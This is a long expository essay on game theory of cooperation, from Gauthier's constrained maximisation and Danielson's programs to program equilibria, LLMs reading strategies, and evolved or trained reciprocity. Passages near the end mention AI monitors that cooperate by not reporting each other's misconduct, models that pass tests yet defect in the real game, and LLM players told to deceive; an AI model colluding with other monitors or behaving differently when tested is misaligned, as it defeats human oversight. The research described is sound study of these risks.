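Evidence on the first of these is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes in which players could decline to play a prisoner's dilemma. People who intended to cooperate did better than when they had to play, and under some conditions they did better than those who intended to defect. These results seem to support Gauthier only in part. They suggest that a cooperative disposition can benefit the person who has it, but not that people can recognise one in others. Players who expected cooperation seem to have judged others by their own tendency to cooperate, without reading anyone's character, and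 cooperators were therefore more willing to play.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use translucency to explain why people cooperate in experiments where defection is dominant. In their model, a player believes that the others may detect a switch in strategy. Suppose Rose thinks there is a chance t that Bill would sense her decision to keep her cap and would then keep his. Defecting is worth 3(1 − t) + t, or 3 − 2t, so she does at least as well by cooperating if t is 1/2 or more. With this assumption, Capraro and Halpern reproduce many of the regularities in how people play the prisoner's dilemma and several other games. But Rose cooperates because she fears that Bill would detect her defection, so she is not a constrained maximiser, and by Gauthier's standard her cooperation is as morally neutral as tit-for-tat.

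A cheat benefits from passing for a constrained maximiser, and each success raises q. In the example with equal shares, constraint stops being the better strategy once cheats succeed more than about 22% of the time. Gauthier accepts that constrained maximisers have to be good at detecting other people's dispositions, and argues that they have a strong incentive to improve. But cheats also have an incentive to get better at hiding their dispositions, and the theory doesn't determine which side will improve faster.

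Gauthier also takes everyone else's disposition as fixed when he asks which one an agent should have. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument may then apply only to a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. If two rational actors meet and both have to choose, he argues, they will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. The example shows part of the difficulty. Against a constrained maximiser, constraint earns about 1.67 and straightforward maximisation earns 1.4. Against a straightforward maximiser, constraint earns 0.8 and straightforward maximisation earns 1. Each disposition is the best reply to itself, so the choice between them is another stag hunt. An agent should choose constraint only if it thinks there is at least a three-sevenths probability that the other will too.

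This matters less to a programmer adding one agent to an existing population, because that agent is a newcomer among rule-followers. It matters again if the other programmers are revising their agents at the same time.

### Why carry out the plan?

Suppose Rose has correctly recognised Bill as a constrained maximiser and has already handed over her cap. Bill can gain nothing more from his disposition, and keeping his cap would get him 3 instead of 2. Many critics grant that Bill benefited from having the disposition but deny that acting on it is rational now. Gauthier replies with his last premise, that if a disposition is rational, so are the acts it leads to.

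That premise would justify much more than keeping promises. In an ultimatum game over ten dollars, a responder who would refuse anything less than nine dollars can expect to get nine from a proposer who knows this. But if the proposer offers eight anyway, refusing means losing eight dollars, which few people would call rational. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021) argues that commitment can increase the common good in games of trust, but that in a game like this one it only gets an individual a larger share of a fixed sum, and that even commitments that harm the common good can evolve. The same article argues that commitment helps explain people's taste for revenge as well as their concern with sincerity and with whether others *would* have done the same for them. A constrained maximiser shares that last concern. If the theory is right, Gauthier has described part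 of human psychology, but the advantages of commitment do not by themselves distinguish its moral forms from the rest.

Sugden gives Gauthier some support with a game in which neither player can gain by cheating. Two footballers on the same team must each go left or right without communicating. If both go left, their team has a 10% chance of scoring; if both go right, the chance is 11%; if they choose differently, it is zero. Going right together is plainly best, but each has a reason to go right only if the other will, so reasoning about their own best replies doesn't tell either of them what to do. Sugden concludes that the players have to ask what *we* should do, and then each do their part. A constrained maximiser reasons in a similar way, except that it chooses its part in a bargain between people with different goals. Since ordinary reasoning about best replies is incomplete even for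 teammates, departing from it in the prisoner's dilemma looks less arbitrary. The parallel is only partial, because a footballer who goes right is also making a best reply if her teammate does, whereas Bill is not making a best reply when he gives up his cap.

Some game theorists would reject the question. For them, a player's payoffs already record what that player would choose, so a player who cooperates cannot have been in a prisoner's dilemma. Sugden avoids this objection by defining a payoff as the value a player would put on an outcome if the choice of outcome were hers alone. Bill can then prefer 3 to 2 in that sense, while whether he should take the 3 remains open.

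### Danielson's programs

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson asks what kind of player someone should build rather than what Bill should choose. Each agent is a computer program defined by a strategy, a rule the designer chooses in advance. A program written to cooperate with certain partners never reconsiders once a partner has cooperated. It always acts on its disposition, but only because it has no opportunity to take the extra payoff. This approach therefore doesn't answer the Foole for a person who can reconsider.

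Danielson wrote his agents in the programming language Prolog and let them examine one another before they moved, so each could base its move on its partner's strategy. His comparison involves four main kinds of agent:

- An *unconditional cooperator* cooperates with everyone.
- A *conditional cooperator*, his version of Gauthier's constrained maximiser, cooperates if its partner would cooperate in return.
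- A *reciprocal cooperator* cooperates only if its partner would cooperate in return *and* would defect otherwise.
- A *straightforward maximiser*, in this single game, defects against everyone.

With Rose and Bill's payoffs, an agent of the kind in each row gets the following from a partner of the kind in each column:

| | Unconditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Straightforward maximiser |
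|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Straightforward maximiser** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as every other kind against every partner. If all four kinds are equally common, it averages 2, compared with 1.75 for the conditional cooperator, 1.5 for the straightforward maximiser and 1 for the unconditional cooperator. Its entire advantage over the conditional cooperator comes from unconditional cooperators. They would give up their caps whatever it did, and it cooperates only when cooperating changes its partner's behaviour.

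These results assume that every pair of programs can reach a decision, which is not always true. If one program does whatever its partner does and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both. Two programs that each try to work out the other's move before choosing their own can also run forever. Philipps explains that even two reciprocal cooperators can get stuck, because each would exploit a partner that cooperated regardless, so neither can safely commit first. If they defect whenever they get stuck, the reciprocal cooperator's average falls to 1.75, the same as the conditional cooperator's, and in a population of only reciprocal cooperators each gets 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Danielson managed to write approximations of both conditional and reciprocal cooperation that cooperate with copies of themselves. Philipps proposes that, by default, two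 agents with the same rule cooperate if the rule itself does not settle what they should do.

A reciprocal cooperator also needs more information, because it has to find out how its partner would respond to both cooperation and defection. If a share x of the population cooperates unconditionally, this extra information adds only x to the agent's payoff per encounter, so it isn't worth getting if doing so lowers the payoff by more than x. It adds nothing once the unconditional cooperators have gone. Danielson devotes a chapter of *Artificial Morality* to information and its costs.

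### Is the reciprocal cooperator a moral monster?

Philipps illustrates the difference between conditional and reciprocal cooperators with two merchants. The conditional cooperator always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocal cooperator does so only if the customer bargains. Gauthier called Danielson's reciprocal cooperator a moral monster, and Danielson devoted a chapter to the charge. He defended his agent by asking what would happen to a society made up entirely of each kind.

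Conditional cooperators support unconditional cooperators, whom straightforward maximisers exploit. If a population of these three kinds has a share x of unconditional cooperators and a share s of straightforward maximisers, a conditional cooperator earns 2 − s on average and a straightforward maximiser earns 1 + 2x. When half the population cooperates unconditionally and a tenth are straightforward maximisers, the maximisers average 2 and the conditional cooperators 1.9, so cheating spreads. Without any maximisers, the share of unconditional cooperators can drift up to half, just as it can among discriminators.

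If reciprocal cooperators replace the conditional ones, they get as much from unconditional cooperators as the cheats do, and they also cooperate with each other. Their average payoff is therefore always higher than the cheats', by an amount equal to the reciprocal cooperators' share of the population. Both the cheats and the unconditional cooperators eventually disappear.

The argument is valid as a prediction about the model, but it has an unpleasant consequence as a moral defence. Philipps compares it to a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will starve. Applied to people, he says, the same reasoning would lead us to get rid of asylum-seekers to deprive neo-Nazis of targets. He concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed. His examples go further than the reciprocal cooperator, which only declines to cooperate with unconditional cooperators.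 But they show that the defence treats the disappearance of unconditional cooperators only as a way to stop cheats, and ignores what happens to the cooperators themselves.

Philipps also doubts that the reciprocal cooperator is always the more rational of the two. Its readiness to exploit others gives them good reason to distrust it, and bargaining over everything takes time. He cites Max Weber's observation that department stores with fixed low prices were a great commercial success, although the practice began for religious and moral reasons. There is also no obvious point at which an agent should stop refining its rule. Gauthier's rule depends on a partner's move and Danielson's on the partner's rule, and a further rule could identify reciprocal cooperators and defect against them. There are four rules of Gauthier's type, 16 of Danielson's and 65,536 at the next level. Philipps suspects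 that whenever morality and rationality seem to coincide at one level, they will diverge again at a higher one.

Which disposition does best also depends on the game. Danielson thought the game of Chicken as important as the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, as when two drivers head straight at each other and neither swerves. Rose and Bill's game becomes Chicken if a lone cooperator gets 1 and two defectors get 0. An agent that visibly always defects then gets 3 from any partner that makes its best reply, which is to cooperate and get 1. A conditional cooperator defects against such an agent and gets 0. Philipps notes that the successful rule here is to act like a bully, tough with the soft and soft with the tough. The transparency that helps agents make credible promises in the prisoner's dilemma helps them make credible threats in Chicken.

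### What the method assumes

Both Gauthier and Danielson wanted to justify morality without using moral ideas as premises. Critics reply that they assume too much, because they justify morality but not maximising payoffs, and they use a single number for every kind of benefit. Gauthier's agents also restrain themselves only for the sake of fair arrangements, so he has to explain fairness through his theory of bargaining without assuming it. Danielson answers the first complaint by saying that every argument has to start somewhere. He asks why a selfish agent would accept constraints because selfishness is the hardest case, but he does not claim that people are selfish. This is a reasonable way to test whether cooperation can survive, but it cannot show that what survives is morality, as the dispute over the reciprocal cooperator illustrates.

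Later work was less ambitious. According to the encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality*, Danielson expected in his book that ethics would solve problems that game theory considers impossible, such as cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, while Binmore and Skyrms expected less of it. Danielson later turned to evolutionary models. Other researchers had found that many kinds of reciprocal preference could survive evolution, and conjectured that fewer would survive in competition with one another. In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) tested this conjecture in a variety of games, using simulated agents whose reciprocal preferences could differ.

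Reciprocity proved necessary for the best cooperative outcomes, but not sufficient. In some simulations agents raced for what Danielson calls the "moral high ground", and in others their preferences went through unstable cycles. When he built in mechanisms for reciprocity, hierarchies emerged in which some agents exploited fellow cooperators. He expects interactions that evolve around reciprocity to be complex, suboptimal and resistant to change. Programs other than the one Gauthier called a monster can therefore exploit fellow cooperators, and a designer who eliminates every unconditional defector may still have to deal with this exploitation.

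## What changes when agents can read each other's programs?

Gauthier assumed that people can recognise each other's dispositions at least sometimes, and critics doubted that anyone would act on a cooperative disposition once the other side had kept its promise. Software avoids much of this difficulty. A program follows its code, as Danielson's agents did, and its designer can give the other side a copy before the game. Such inspection is hardly possible between people but trivial for computer systems, as Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

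Suppose Rose and Bill each write a program to play a single round for them. Each program receives the other's *source code*, the text that its programmer wrote, and then cooperates or defects. Rose and Bill will never meet again, and nobody else will hear what happened.

### Rules that wait for each other

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nigel Howard was probably the first to systematically study strategies that depend on the other player's strategy. Such strategies can leave the outcome undecided. If both players adopt the rule "do what the other does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy it.

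Howard avoided the problem by arranging games in levels. At the lowest level, Rose and Bill choose moves. One level up, Bill chooses a rule that responds to Rose's move. At the next level, Rose chooses a rule that responds to Bill's rule. Each rule refers only to the level below, so every pair of rules has a definite outcome.

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium at that third level. Suppose Bill's rule is to imitate Rose, and Rose's is to cooperate with an imitator and defect against anyone else, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would. If Bill stops imitating, Rose defects and he gets at most 1. If Rose defects against an imitator, Bill defects too, and she gets 1 instead of 2.

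The drawback is that somebody has to decide which program imitates and which responds to imitation. If Rose and Bill write their programs independently, each program may try to work out the other's move before choosing its own, which leads to the same endless regress that Danielson's programs had to avoid. Researchers have found three ways to avoid it.

### Matching copies

A program can decide whether to cooperate without predicting what the other will do. It compares the other program's source code with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. J. V. Howard described such a program in 1988, and Moshe Tennenholtz used the same idea in 2004, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) recount in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

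If Rose and Bill both submit this program, the texts match and each gets 2. If Rose submits anything else, Bill's program defects and she gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called such a pair a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium between programs that can read one another's code before acting. Defecting is still better against any fixed move by Bill, but Rose is now choosing a program, and changing it makes Bill's program defect.

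Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, provided that nobody gets less than their security level. Rose and Bill can therefore reach any weighted average of the four cells that gives each of them at least 1. One example is the lopsided division from the repeated game, 7/3 for Rose and 4/3 for Bill. Bill's program always cooperates, Rose's cooperates with probability 2/3, and each defects if the other's text is not the expected one. Repetition could support this division only if δ was high enough, whereas open programs can support it in a single round.

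This method is fragile because it depends on the exact text. Suppose Bill adds a comment to his copy, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. The two programs still follow the same rule, but their texts differ, so both defect and each gets 1. Two versions in different programming languages would fail in the same way. A designer could add a list of acceptable texts, but it would include only programs the designer had thought of.

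### Looking for a proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. Barasz and colleagues study one called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

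Less obviously, two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate and neither has any instruction to go first. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that in talks to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% expected the proof searches to fail and both programs to defect.

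The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. It applies to any proof system that can handle ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if *p* has a proof, then *p* is true" for some statement *p*, it can also prove *p* itself. This is surprising because we would expect a good system to prove the "if" statement for every *p*, not only for those it can already prove.

Let *p* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *p* has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, so *p* will be true. This implication follows from the two programs' code, so the system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove *p* itself. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

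Critch and colleagues outline the underlying argument, which uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate."

1. Suppose S has a proof. The system can then prove S, and it can also prove that S has a proof. Together these give a proof that both programs will cooperate.
2. The programs find that proof, so they cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if S has a proof, both programs will cooperate. But this is exactly what S says, so the steps amount to a proof of S.
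4. Since S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The same argument does not make FairBots defect, because they act on proofs of cooperation and not on proofs of defection.

Barasz and colleagues mostly ignored limits on computing power. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that only search for proofs up to a certain length. Two such programs cooperate if the limit is high enough and defect if it is too low to find any proof. They can have different code and even be written in different programming languages. Trying every possible string of characters to find a proof would take impractically long, but Critch and colleagues note that the programs could try the known proof of mutual cooperation first and finish almost at once.

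FairBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, getting 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. Their alternative, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector before it cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it exploits unconditional cooperators, so it faces the same moral objection as the reciprocal cooperator.

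### Simulating the other program

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler way out of the regress in 2019. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move.

If Rose and Bill both submit this program, Rose's may run Bill's, which may run Rose's again, and so on. But each run has a probability ε of cooperating without starting another, so the chain eventually ends. The average chain has 1/ε runs. If ε is 0.05, that is 20 runs, and the chance of more than 100 is about 0.6%. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both programs always cooperate.

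If Bill submits a program that always defects, Rose's cooperates only with probability ε. Bill then gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise:

3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

Cooperating would give him 2, so he can't gain by defecting as long as ε is at most 1/2. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. If his program cooperates with probability *c*, Rose's cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*c*, and Bill's expected payoff is

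1 + 2ε + *c*(1 − 2ε).

This rises with *c* whenever ε is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues explain that these programs in effect simulate a repeated game in which 1 − ε is the chance of another round. Requiring ε to be at most 1/2 is therefore the same as requiring δ to be at least 1/2 in a repeated game.

A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but increases its average running time. The table compares the programs' payoffs, assuming the proof searches have a high enough limit. A reworded copy follows the same rule but has different text.

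| | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-matching program** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Simulating program** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 − ε |

Rose and Bill can use different methods. Oesterheld proved that if one submits the simulating program and the other a FairBot, both programs cooperate and neither player can gain by switching to another program.

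With three players, however, each simulation may have to run two more programs, so it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is small, the number of simulations grows out of control. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine in advance how deep the simulations can go. With shared randomness, simulating programs can reach any feasible payoffs above the players' security levels. They also prove that without it, simulation cannot produce every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's theorem.

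### Bad equilibria and threats

Making the programs readable does not remove the old equilibrium. If Bill submits a program that always defects, Rose can do no better than to submit one too. Openness can even cause defection. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, because here a proof of defection is self-fulfilling, even though the program never exploits anyone and so seems kinder than FairBot. Critch and colleagues suggest that two institutions that cooperate only because they give each other the benefit of the doubt could also end up defecting if they became transparent.

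Even experts find such outcomes hard to predict. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if this program cooperates, the other will defect". As an easy exercise, they ask how it treats an unconditional cooperator, and answer that it cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses Löb's theorem to refute this answer. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the program can prove that it will defect, it can therefore prove the whole statement, and so it defects. Löb's theorem then implies that the program can indeed prove that it will defect, so it defects against the unconditional cooperator.

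Duclaux and colleagues also determined what happens when FairBot, with a limit on its search, meets the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Critch and colleagues had left this question open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program's code produces the other program, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the other program cooperates. In Rose and Bill's game, FairBot would get 3 and its partner nothing.

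Openness also makes threats credible here, as it does in Chicken. Suppose Rose submits a program that cooperates 60% of the time if it can verify that Bill's program always cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If Bill reads it before writing his own and can't make her change it, his best reply is to always cooperate. He then gets 1.2 and Rose gets 2.4, whereas if he refuses, he gets at most 1. But Bill could make the same demand of Rose, and if they submit such programs at the same time, both defect.

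A threat can extract more when the punishment is worse. Critch and colleagues pose a design problem with a third move, *encroach*, which is more tempting than defecting and more harmful. If Rose encroaches, the best Bill can do is encroach too, which gives each of them 0. By threatening to encroach, Rose's program could therefore make Bill hand over his cap even if she cooperates only one time in ten. He would get 0.2 and she would get 2.9. Without the third move he would refuse, because he could be sure of getting 1 by defecting.

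Simulations by Duclaux and colleagues provide some evidence that populations can avoid the bad equilibria. Each population started with a mix of eight programs, and higher-scoring programs became more common. The payoffs differed from Rose and Bill's, with cooperation lowering a program's own score by 1 and raising its partner's by 3. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under one possible answer, every population ended in full cooperation, and under the other, about 96% did. Other programs could have led to different results, and cooperation is not always good for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check one another, where mutual cooperation could mean that neither reports the other's misconduct.

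### Language models as readers and writers of strategies

Programs were long poor at reading each other's code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received their opponents' source code, the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models can now read some strategies accurately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was a meaningless string. Models had more trouble with strategies that used randomness.

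Checking whether a program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator is easier than checking whether it will cooperate with the program reading it, as FairBot must. But a program that passes the easier check may still defect against the program reading it, and an unconditional cooperator passes even though it never punishes defection.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, each player wrote a program that could read the opponent's code, and the two programs then played ten rounds. Before writing the next program, each player could study the opponent's last one. Some players were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

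The deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents, and every type generally scored highest against the cooperative type. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players switched from complicated code to variants of tit-for-tat. They still adapted to each other between stages. GPT-4o, which judged the programs, found that they failed to react to the opponent's previous program in only 9.9% of cases. But each program played ten rounds, so reciprocity could support cooperation even if no program read the other's code. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can write such programs, but not that open code made the players more cooperative.

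When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate evolution, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, simple payoff maximisers took over the population.

Glass used strategies written in plain English instead of code. In his game, the first player has 60 units and either splits them equally with the second player or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and applied the first player's. Glass paired each of the nine strategies with all nine, including itself, which produced 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 with 78.

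The highest-scoring strategy was Mirror, which shares if the other player would share with it. It scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always keeping everything. Two Mirrors face the same ambiguity as two of Nigel Howard's imitators, because their rules would allow them either to both share or to both refuse. Claude, the model that applied the rules, decided that they would share. Glass attributes this outcome to Claude, since the strategies don't determine it. A different judge could have made two Mirrors refuse.

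Two of the nine strategies treated unconditional sharers in opposite ways. Cooperation Coalition refused to share with them because they support selfish players, while Chivalry protected them by refusing to share with anyone who would exploit them. Glass simulated evolution under strong selection from 2,000 random starting populations. In about 80% of cases the unconditional sharers almost disappeared, and in the rest they survived alongside Chivalry. A designer can therefore discourage selfish players without getting rid of the most generous ones, but in this simulation the protective strategy usually needed a favorable starting population. On Glass's scale, the recipient also gained about five times what the giver lost by sharing, compared with twice in Rose and Bill's game.

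Agents built on Anthropic's Claude language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of formal mathematics for the study by Duclaux and colleagues, and a computer checked every theorem. The theorems establish how pairs of short programs would play, so there is no need to run the programs' enormous proof searches.

### Why a neural network is harder to read

The programs in these studies are short and human-readable. A neural network stores what it has learned in *weights*, which in a large language model are billions of numbers. The weights determine the model's output as fully as code would, apart from any deliberate randomness, but you can't simply look up in them whether the model cooperates with those who would cooperate in return. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about a large network's output may be difficult or impossible, so FairBot could defect against a perfectly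 cooperative network. Copy-matching would still work on two identical sets of weights, but a little more training would break the match.

Bill can simulate Rose's model without understanding its weights, by running it and seeing what it does. But he needs a working copy and has to give it the same information that it will have in the real game. Rose may not want to hand over a valuable model to someone whose interests differ from hers.

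Alternatively, the model can write a short program that acts in its place, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. People can inspect and test such a program, and may be able to prove things about it. But they can't learn from it what the model would do if it could override the program, so the other side also needs assurance that the program it has read is the one that will act.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests using language models instead of formal proofs to interpret other agents' code approximately. Glass goes further, arguing that we usually know an organisation, a person or an AI system through a description based on investigation, which a language model can interpret. A language model can recognise a reworded strategy, but it can also make mistakes. In Glass's game the description is the strategy, so no player can act differently from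 its description, whereas a description of a real agent may be wrong.

Programs can cooperate without being certain of what the other will do. Critch and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. If *q* is 0.9, two such programs both cooperate at least 80% of the time. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about each other, such as the results of a few tests or the fact that both agents come from the same model family. One of their programs cooperates if its partner is sufficiently likely to be of a kind that would cooperate with it, so it can be exploited, unlike FairBot. In their simulations, more information generally led to more cooperation.

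The effect of information about another agent's program depends on whether it reveals a change in behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game (leaving aside equilibria in which players randomise between programs). Suppose Bill tests Rose's model on a thousand practice games and it cooperates in all of them. If Rose could have submitted a model that passes the same tests and defects in the real game, and Bill could have done the same, then both will defect, just as they would without any tests. To deter Rose from cheating, Bill needs tests that her model cannot distinguish from the real game.

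## How have reciprocity and fairness been trained or evolved into artificial agents?

Tit-for-tat, FairBot and Danielson's agents follow rules that a person wrote. Nobody knows how to write such a rule directly into a neural network's weights, and even with a simple program the designer may not know which rule will do well. A designer can instead produce the behaviour indirectly, by letting strategies compete in a simulated population, rewarding a learning agent for acting morally, or building an agent that works out what others value and treats them accordingly.

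### Evolving agreements

In *Evolutionary Machine Ethics*, Han and Pereira survey their simulations of agents that can recognise intentions, make commitments, apologise or feel something like guilt. Each ability is a strategy in a game, competing with strategies that lack it. From time to time, an agent compares its payoff with another's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to copy the other's strategy. An ability that lowers an agent's payoff overall therefore tends to disappear.

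An agent that recognises intentions uses experience and observation to estimate whether its partner means to cooperate, instead of only reacting to the last move. Han and Pereira lowered such agents' payoffs to account for the mental effort. The agents still prevailed over tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and they increased cooperation, even when moves sometimes went wrong. When an agent can't judge intentions accurately and with confidence, the ability is less useful, and the agent does better to ask for a commitment.

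*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models commitment in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with 1 subtracted from each of Rose and Bill's payoffs. In the cap example, Rose can pay *a* to propose that both cooperate. If Bill accepts but keeps his cap, he must pay her compensation *m*. If he refuses, they don't play, and each still has a cap worth 1. Besides unconditional cooperators and defectors, the population includes two kinds of agent that take advantage of proposers. *Fake committers* accept the deal and then defect. *Commitment free-riders* never propose a deal, but they cooperate when someone else has paid to arrange one and otherwise defect.

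Two proposers each get 2 − *a*/2 on average, because either may end up paying for the deal. A proposer who meets a free-rider gets 2 − *a*, and the free-rider gets 2, but two free-riders get only 1 each. In an equal mix of the two, proposers therefore do better when

(2 − *a*/2) + (2 − *a*) > 2 + 1,

which means that *a* must be less than 2/3. Against a fake committer, the proposer gets *m* − *a* and the fake committer gets 3 − *m*. The same comparison shows that *m* must be more than 1 + 3*a*/4. If a deal costs 0.25 to arrange, the compensation has to exceed about 1.19.

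In simulations with 100 agents and compensation of 4, nearly all agents were proposers most of the time when arranging a deal cost little. Raising the compensation above a certain level made little difference. Punishing defectors without a prior agreement, at a similarly small cost to the punisher, required a penalty of about 14 to produce as much cooperation. Free-riders took over when deals cost too much. But if proposers could insist on splitting the cost, deals remained viable up to a cost of 2, where each player's share equals their gain from cooperation.

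In the model, the proposer always collects compensation from cheats. Han and colleagues note that if the proposer collects it only some of the time, the average amount collected per cheat has to meet the same condition. With compensation of 4 and a cost of 0.25, the proposer must collect it from at least three in ten cheats.

In a group, refusing to play when some members won't commit also punishes those who will. Han and Pereira found that it was often better, especially in large groups, to play anyway and restrict non-contributors' benefits, even when the restriction was quite costly.

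### The price of an apology

If an agreement covers many rounds, a single mistake can end it. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) studied agreements to cooperate in every round of a repeated game. The costs and benefits of cooperating were the same as Rose and Bill's, and games lasted ten rounds on average. Arranging an agreement cost 0.25, and whoever broke it paid 4. Without apologies, the most successful agents proposed an agreement, kept it, and defected for the rest of the game once it was broken. This strategy is harsher than tit-for-tat, but agents still cooperated more than in populations that couldn't make agreements.

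Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let a player who had defected keep the agreement going by giving the other some of their payoff as an apology. If the apology is smaller than the 1 that Rose gains by defecting, she can defect and apologise in every round and come out ahead. In the simulations, apologies this small allowed fake committers to take over, and players cooperated less than they did without apologies. When the apology was larger than 1, the best agents cooperated, apologised for their mistakes and forgave others who did the same. They did best when the apology was between 1 and 4, so that defecting and apologising left a player worse off than cooperating but better off than breaking the agreement. With a 10% error rate, they stayed ahead of the vengeful agents until the apology reached about 7.

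Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call an apology sincere if the agent gives up enough payoff to make it. Sincerity in this sense separates agents that defect by accident from those that defect for profit, and it doesn't require regret.

Han and Pereira model guilt with agents that count their own defections and, on reaching a threshold, punish themselves and change their behaviour. Agents that did this regardless of what their partners did lost out to agents without guilt. Cooperation could thrive only if agents atoned on condition that a partner who had defected also atoned.

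All these results depend on which strategies the researchers put into the population and how agents change strategy. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that copying successful neighbours makes sense only for a player who doesn't understand the game, since one who understood it would compare the payoffs of its own options. The simulations show which abilities can survive among imitators, but a designer training one language model needs a different method.

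### Rewarding a model for acting morally

*Reinforcement learning* makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. The reward can be the payoff from a game, but the designer can also define one that represents a moral principle. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this for two principles. For Rose, their rewards would be:

Utilitarian reward = Rose's payoff + Bill's payoff

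Rule-based reward = −ξ if Rose defects after Bill cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.

They set ξ, the penalty, at 3. They also tried a combined reward, which adds the rule-based reward to the agent's own payoff. In Rose and Bill's game, Rose's rewards are as follows when Bill cooperated in the previous round:

| This round | Own payoff | Utilitarian | Rule-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
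| **Both cooperate** | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Only Bill defects** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Only Rose defects** | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | 2 | −3 | −2 |

The utilitarian reward always favours cooperation, and it is the same whichever player ends up with both caps. If Bill cooperated in the previous round, the rule-based reward penalises her for defecting even if he is about to defect himself, because it depends on his previous move and not his current one. If he defected in the previous round, the whole rule-based column becomes 0, and the combined reward equals her own payoff, which favours defection.

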